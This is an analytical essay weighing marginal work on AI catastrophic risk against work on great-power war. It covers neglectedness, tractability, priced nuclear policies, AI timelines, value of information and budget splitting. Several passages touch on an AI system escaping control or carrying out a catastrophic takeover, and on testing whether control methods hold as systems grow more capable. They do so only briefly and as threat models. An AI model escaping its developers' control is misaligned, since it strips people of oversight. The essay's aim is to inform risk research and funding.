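A newcomer achieves about 34 times as much on AI as on war using the old count of people working on AI risk, and about five times as much if 3,000 people already work on it. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the difference in how many people work on each risk, because the two risks are almost the same size. The risk from AI would have to be only about 1.2%, less than a quarter of the risk from war, for a newcomer to achieve as much on war as on AI.

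The model favors AI at the margin but supports a nearly even split overall. If all 16,000 people could be assigned afresh, about 7,900 would work on AI and 8,100 on war. Since diplomats can't easily retrain as computer scientists, the balance would have to shift mainly through newcomers, who should keep choosing AI until that field has about 12,500 people. The field grew by about 40% a year between the counts of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. At that rate, it would grow from 3,000 to 12,500 in a little over four years, so the argument for choosing AI because it is neglected could stop applying within one career.

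Money is harder to count than people because the total depends so much on which spending is included. One American programme to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction spends about $90 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours. The United States spent $801 billion on its military in 2021. Someone who believes that armies deter war could count most of that as spending to prevent it, which would make war one of the least neglected problems in the world.

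### How hard each risk is to reduce

80,000 Hours guesses that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than cutting a specific risk by the same amount. Its example of a specific risk was a catastrophe from biotechnology, not AI, and it warned that the calculation was very rough.

If the guess held for AI but each doubling of effort on war removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, AI's lead in the table would grow from a factor of five to more than fifty. But this would probably count the number of people working on war twice, because the table already allows for it and 80,000 Hours gives it as one reason that progress on war is difficult.

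There are better reasons to think the risk of war is hard to reduce. Scholars of international relations disagree about basic questions, such as when deterrence works and whether trade makes countries more peaceful. Some argue that large nuclear arsenals make great-power wars rarer but small wars more common, so even someone with influence over policy may not know which policies to support.

Reducing the risk from AI may be no easier. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which most respondents said alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend, was harder than other problems in AI. Some people think it is close to impossible unless all AI development stops. If each doubling of effort removed 1% of the AI risk and 10% of the war risk, a hundred newcomers to a field of 3,000 would achieve about half as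 much on AI as on war. Tractability could therefore reverse the ranking, and it is the term with the least evidence.

### Pricing a specific policy

A funder chooses between projects, not between whole fields, and there are some estimates of what particular projects on nuclear war would achieve. Williams and colleagues asked the participants in their 2024 study about a crisis communications network, an encrypted system built to survive attack, through which the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states could talk in pairs or as a group.

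The median expert gave the network a 15% chance of existing within a few years, and a 25% chance if a non-profit team received $500 million to campaign for it. The median expert also thought the network would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe (at least 10 million deaths by 2045) by a quarter. A quarter of the 5% risk is 1.25 percentage points. The money raises the chance of that reduction by 10 percentage points, so it lowers the risk by 0.125 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for two other policies. In a failsafe review, a government looks for ways its own nuclear weapons might go off or be launched by mistake.

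| Policy and group | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million | Cut in nuclear risk if adopted | Points removed by the money | Points removed, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications network, experts | 15%, 25% | 25% | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Failsafe reviews, experts | 15%, 30% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| AI risk assessment, experts | 20%, 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Communications network, superforecasters | 10%, 18% | 15% | 0.012 | 0.008 |
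| Failsafe reviews, superforecasters | 7%, 10% | 10% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| AI risk assessment, superforecasters | 9%, 12% | 7% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The last two columns differ because multiplying several medians does not give the median of the products. The second method, which is probably safer, starts from the median percentage-point cut implied by participants' own answers. It also moves the network slightly ahead of the reviews in the experts' ranking. Both groups favoured the network when Williams and colleagues asked them where $500 million should go.

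The experts' figure for the network is about ten times the superforecasters', mostly because the experts started from a risk five times as high. If a war killed ten million people, the experts' 0.125 percentage points would mean 12,500 fewer expected deaths, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' figures give about $420,000 per death prevented. Even that looks cheap compared with the several million dollars per life saved that American regulators often accept for safety rules.

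On the experts' figures, there is still a 75% chance that the campaign spends its $500 million without getting a network built. Sceptics in the study pointed out that some governments have ignored existing hotlines, and that better ones would not address the reasons states might fight. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They asked only about a threshold of 10 million deaths, and much of a policy's value may come from preventing rarer and far larger wars.

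The AI risk assessment is the closest the study comes to pricing an AI policy, but the participants estimated only its effect on nuclear catastrophe. Assuming the network would be just as good at preventing a war that kills a tenth of humanity, $500 million would again remove 0.125 percentage points of risk, because the central estimate for such a war is also 5%. Work on AI itself would match this if it cut a 6% risk by about 2% of its size. Under the doubling model, with 3,000 people in the field and each doubling removing 10% of the risk, that would take about 450 more people. At an assumed $200,000 each a year, $500 million would employ them for between five and six years.

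So a well-chosen war policy could roughly match general work on AI safety, even though far more people already work on war. If we use the superforecasters' lower estimate of the network's value, about 200 people would be enough to match it, and AI would come out ahead. The comparison depends on the invented 10%, but what the average newcomer adds to a field is a poor guide to what its best projects can do.

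Ten experts considered a measure that concerns the great powers more directly, regular high-level talks between the United States and China. Their median estimates were that the talks would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25% and that funding would raise the chance of the talks happening from 45% to 55%. Ten people are too few to rely on, but the estimate matches the one for the network, and the talks would not need North Korea or Pakistan to join.

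### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts from 2026 do not support the common description of war as the near-term danger and AI as the long-term one. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

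The slower forecasts come from a much broader group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AGI by 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. The institute dates AGI's arrival to when more than half of its panel agree that it exists, which could be some time after the first such system is built.

In 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the median date of the next great-power war at 2048. Advanced AI would arrive at about the same time on the slow view of AI progress and about twenty years earlier on the fast view. These AI forecasts are for an automated coder or AGI, though, and superintelligence would come later by an unknown amount of time.

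Definitions account for some of the spread. The Metaculus definition of AGI includes robotics, which could delay the date, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. It also suggests that Metaculus may attract people with an unusual interest in AI. Superforecasters using the Metaculus definition in the 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, but in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. A later deadline can't make the same event less likely, so the wording probably explains much of the difference, although the respondents may not have been the same people.

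The sooner superintelligence is likely to arrive, the weaker the case for saving money to spend on AI safety later. Suppose a foundation can spend its money on AI safety now, or invest it for five years and then do 30% more good with it. If superintelligence arrives during those five years, the saved money does no good. Waiting is better only if the chance of that is below about 23%, since 1.3 × 0.77 is about 1. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project might well put the chance above 23%, while someone who expects AGI around 2050 would put it far below.

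Work on war has no such deadline. A communications network that opened five years late would miss about 7% of the time left until 2100. If the risk of war is steady, the foundation could gain more than it loses by waiting. It should hurry if it thinks the next few years are unusually dangerous, as tension over Taiwan might suggest.

If superintelligent AI arrives soon, attention and money are better spent on people who can contribute at once and on measures that companies or governments can adopt quickly. A student starting a doctorate in 2026 could do little about a system built in 2029, and a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late. If AI arrives later, developers may build it by methods that make today's research useless. 80,000 Hours replies that rules about how companies test and release AI would still help, and that a research community takes years to build.

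The dates also affect the value of long-term peace efforts. If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, most of the years before 2100 in which a great-power war could happen will come after it, in a world whose armies and economies we can't predict. Projects that would lower the risk of war within ten years are a safer choice than ones that would lower it in the 2060s.

### Paying to find out more

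When funders can't tell which effort is better, research that would change their choice may be worth more than either. Suppose a given budget would remove 0.3 points of risk if they spent it on preventing war. The same budget spent on AI safety would remove 1.2 points if the danger from AI is real and 0.04 if it is slight, and they think there is a 25% chance that it is real. AI safety is then the slightly better choice, since it would remove an expected 0.33 points (0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.04).

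A study that showed whether the AI danger was real would let them spend on AI risk if it was and on war risk if it wasn't. The expected result would be 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.525 points. If results are proportional to spending, the study would be worth up to 37% of the budget.

No real study would be that accurate. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer was right, would raise the expected result to 0.44 points and be worth up to 25% of the budget. At 60% accuracy, it would be worth about 8%. If the war effort removed only 0.03 points, the study would be worth nothing at any accuracy, because AI would be the better choice whatever the study found.

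This is a reason to choose research carefully. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least worried participants agreed about most short-run indicators of AI progress, so tracking those indicators won't do much to resolve their disagreement. It would be more useful to test whether methods of controlling AI keep working as systems become more capable, because the two camps expect different results and the answer would help show both how large the risk is and how tractable it is. Studies are also less useful the longer they take, particularly for anyone who expects an automated coder in 2028.

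### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Some disagreements can't be settled by any affordable study. A foundation might then divide its money between rival sets of beliefs, a practice Open Philanthropy has called worldview diversification.

An engineer who worries about control might think a million dollars does ten units of good if spent on AI and one if spent on war. A historian who worries about deterrence might think it does one unit if spent on AI and three if spent on war. A foundation that gives the engineer a 70% chance of being right and the historian 30% would expect 7.3 units from a million dollars spent on AI and 1.6 from the same amount spent on war. To maximize expected value, it would spend its entire budget on AI. Under worldview diversification, it would divide the budget according to the chance that each view is right, so it would spend 30% on war and expect 23% less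 good in total.

That is a large loss, and the reason to accept it is that the units may not be comparable. If the engineer also counts future generations, spending on AI risk might do 10,000 units of good per million dollars instead of ten. It would then get the whole budget even if the foundation thought the engineer had only a 1% chance of being right. Many people would rather not use a method that always gives the whole budget to whoever claims the largest stakes.

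Diminishing returns are a more practical reason to split money between the two risks. A foundation with $500 million to spend may run out of good AI projects before it runs out of money. A person giving $1,000 will not, and can reasonably give all of it to whichever project looks best.

A split also lets the historian and the engineer trade. The historian could use their share to fund ways to verify an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, which the engineer would also value, and the engineer could support the communications network in return.

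### Who is doing the work

The figures above are for an average newcomer, but people's abilities vary widely. 80,000 Hours suggests working on great-power war in general only if one would be at least two or three times as effective there as on a specific risk. The threshold is well below ten because reducing tension between great powers would lower several risks at once, including those from AI and biological weapons.

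A Mandarin speaker with friends in the State Department could easily be better suited to working on great-power war than on AI, and so could a nuclear engineer whose skills would take years to transfer. 80,000 Hours says the scarcest people know two fields, such as foreign policy and AI, and they need not choose between the two risks. Many American national security jobs are closed to foreigners. 80,000 Hours also thinks that work on war is shorter of people who can put policies into effect than of academic research. People with no technical background can work on AI too, for instance in law, journalism or running an organisation.

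Institutions are even less able to switch between the two risks. A foreign ministry can negotiate a channel for handling incidents but can't do much alignment research. An AI company can secure its own systems, but it can't sign a treaty. It would make no sense for either to move its whole budget to the larger risk. The comparison matters most to foundations, legislatures and young people choosing a career, because they can still choose which risk to focus on.

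### Whether worry about one risk crowds out the other

Psychologists have suggested that people have a finite pool of worry, so fear of one danger leaves less for others. If that were true of AI and war, campaigning about one risk would reduce concern about the other.

Polls that Williams and colleagues cite don't fit this idea well. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, 34% of American adults thought a nuclear war was fairly or very likely within ten years. By February 2024, 67% did. Over the same two years, fear of AI got more publicity than ever before, as ChatGPT appeared and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction.

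That is weak evidence, since two different companies ran the polls and nuclear fear might have risen even further without the publicity about AI. The 2022 tournament offers a little more evidence, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons. But a pessimistic person could worry about both risks and still have little time to act on either. Researchers could test this better by having half of a large group read about AI risk, then asking everyone about war.

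Rankings such as the UN's can't show whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other, because one risk can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Money and officials' time, however, are limited. Open Philanthropy paid for both Carlsmith's report on AI and the 2024 nuclear study, so a grant it makes for one risk could reduce its funding for the other. But if a technology investor who would never have funded arms control gives money to work on AI risk, work on war loses no funding.

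### The case for putting war first

The weapons for a great-power war already exist, and one could begin next month. A catastrophe from superintelligent AI depends on several things that have not happened yet, and informed people doubt nearly every one of them. Someone who spends a career preventing war can therefore be sure that the danger is real.

People working to prevent war also have a list of policies to pursue. Williams and colleagues asked about six general policies, including the network, the reviews and an end to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The median expert thought that adopting all six would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 42%. Nobody is likely to get all six adopted. The two groups roughly agree on the share of the risk these policies would remove, even though their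 estimates of the risk itself differ fivefold.

For someone worried about catastrophe, the field may be less crowded than the figure of 13,000 people suggests. The figure covers work on great-power war of any size, and 80,000 Hours suspects that only a small number of people focus on preventing the worst outcomes, such as extinction. A newcomer to that work might have barely more colleagues than a newcomer to AI safety.

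The best argument for working on great-power relations may be one that starts from pessimism about AI. If the people who think alignment is close to impossible are right, only an agreement to stop or slow development would help, and that agreement would need the United States and China. Diplomats might be able to negotiate one, which researchers can't do. Improving relations between the great powers would then be the most valuable work on AI that anyone could do, and it would also lower the risk of war. The argument is much weaker if a few technical advances would make AI safe enough, or if tension between the two countries is as hard to change as 80,000 Hours thinks.

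### The case for putting AI first

Almost everyone has a reason to prevent a great-power war. Presidents, generals, shareholders and voters would all suffer in one, and governments have paid people to avoid it for centuries. Arms manufacturers can profit from tension, but few of them would profit from a nuclear exchange. AI companies earn money by releasing more capable systems quickly, and they would bear only a small part of the harm if one escaped control. Politicians have little to gain before the next election from preventing a disaster that voters have never seen. Because these companies and politicians have little reason to reduce the risk from AI, it needs attention and money from outsiders more than the risk of war does.

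If 80,000 Hours is right, only about as many people work on the main risks from AI worldwide as work for one environmental charity, The Nature Conservancy, which has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. The central estimate for an existential catastrophe is also higher for AI, at 3%, than for war, at 0.4%, so anyone who gives great weight to future generations has a further reason to start with AI.

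Work on AI risk may also be possible only for a short time. People are now choosing how to design AI systems and what to let them do, and they may not be able to change those choices once the systems are more capable than humans. 80,000 Hours argues that even a 10% chance of a very rapid transformation would justify preparing for one now. By contrast, a funder who puts off work on war for five years will still be able to fund most of it.

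Work on AI risk can be worthwhile even if the risk is low. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two researchers who argue that AI will be easy to control, still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. 80,000 Hours compares this to boarding a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, when anyone would want engineers to check it first. A 1% risk is a good reason for someone to work on AI, but not enough to prioritize it over war. With 3,000 people already in the field, a hundred more would reduce that risk by 0.005 percentage points under the doubling model, slightly less than the 0.006 points they would remove by working on war.
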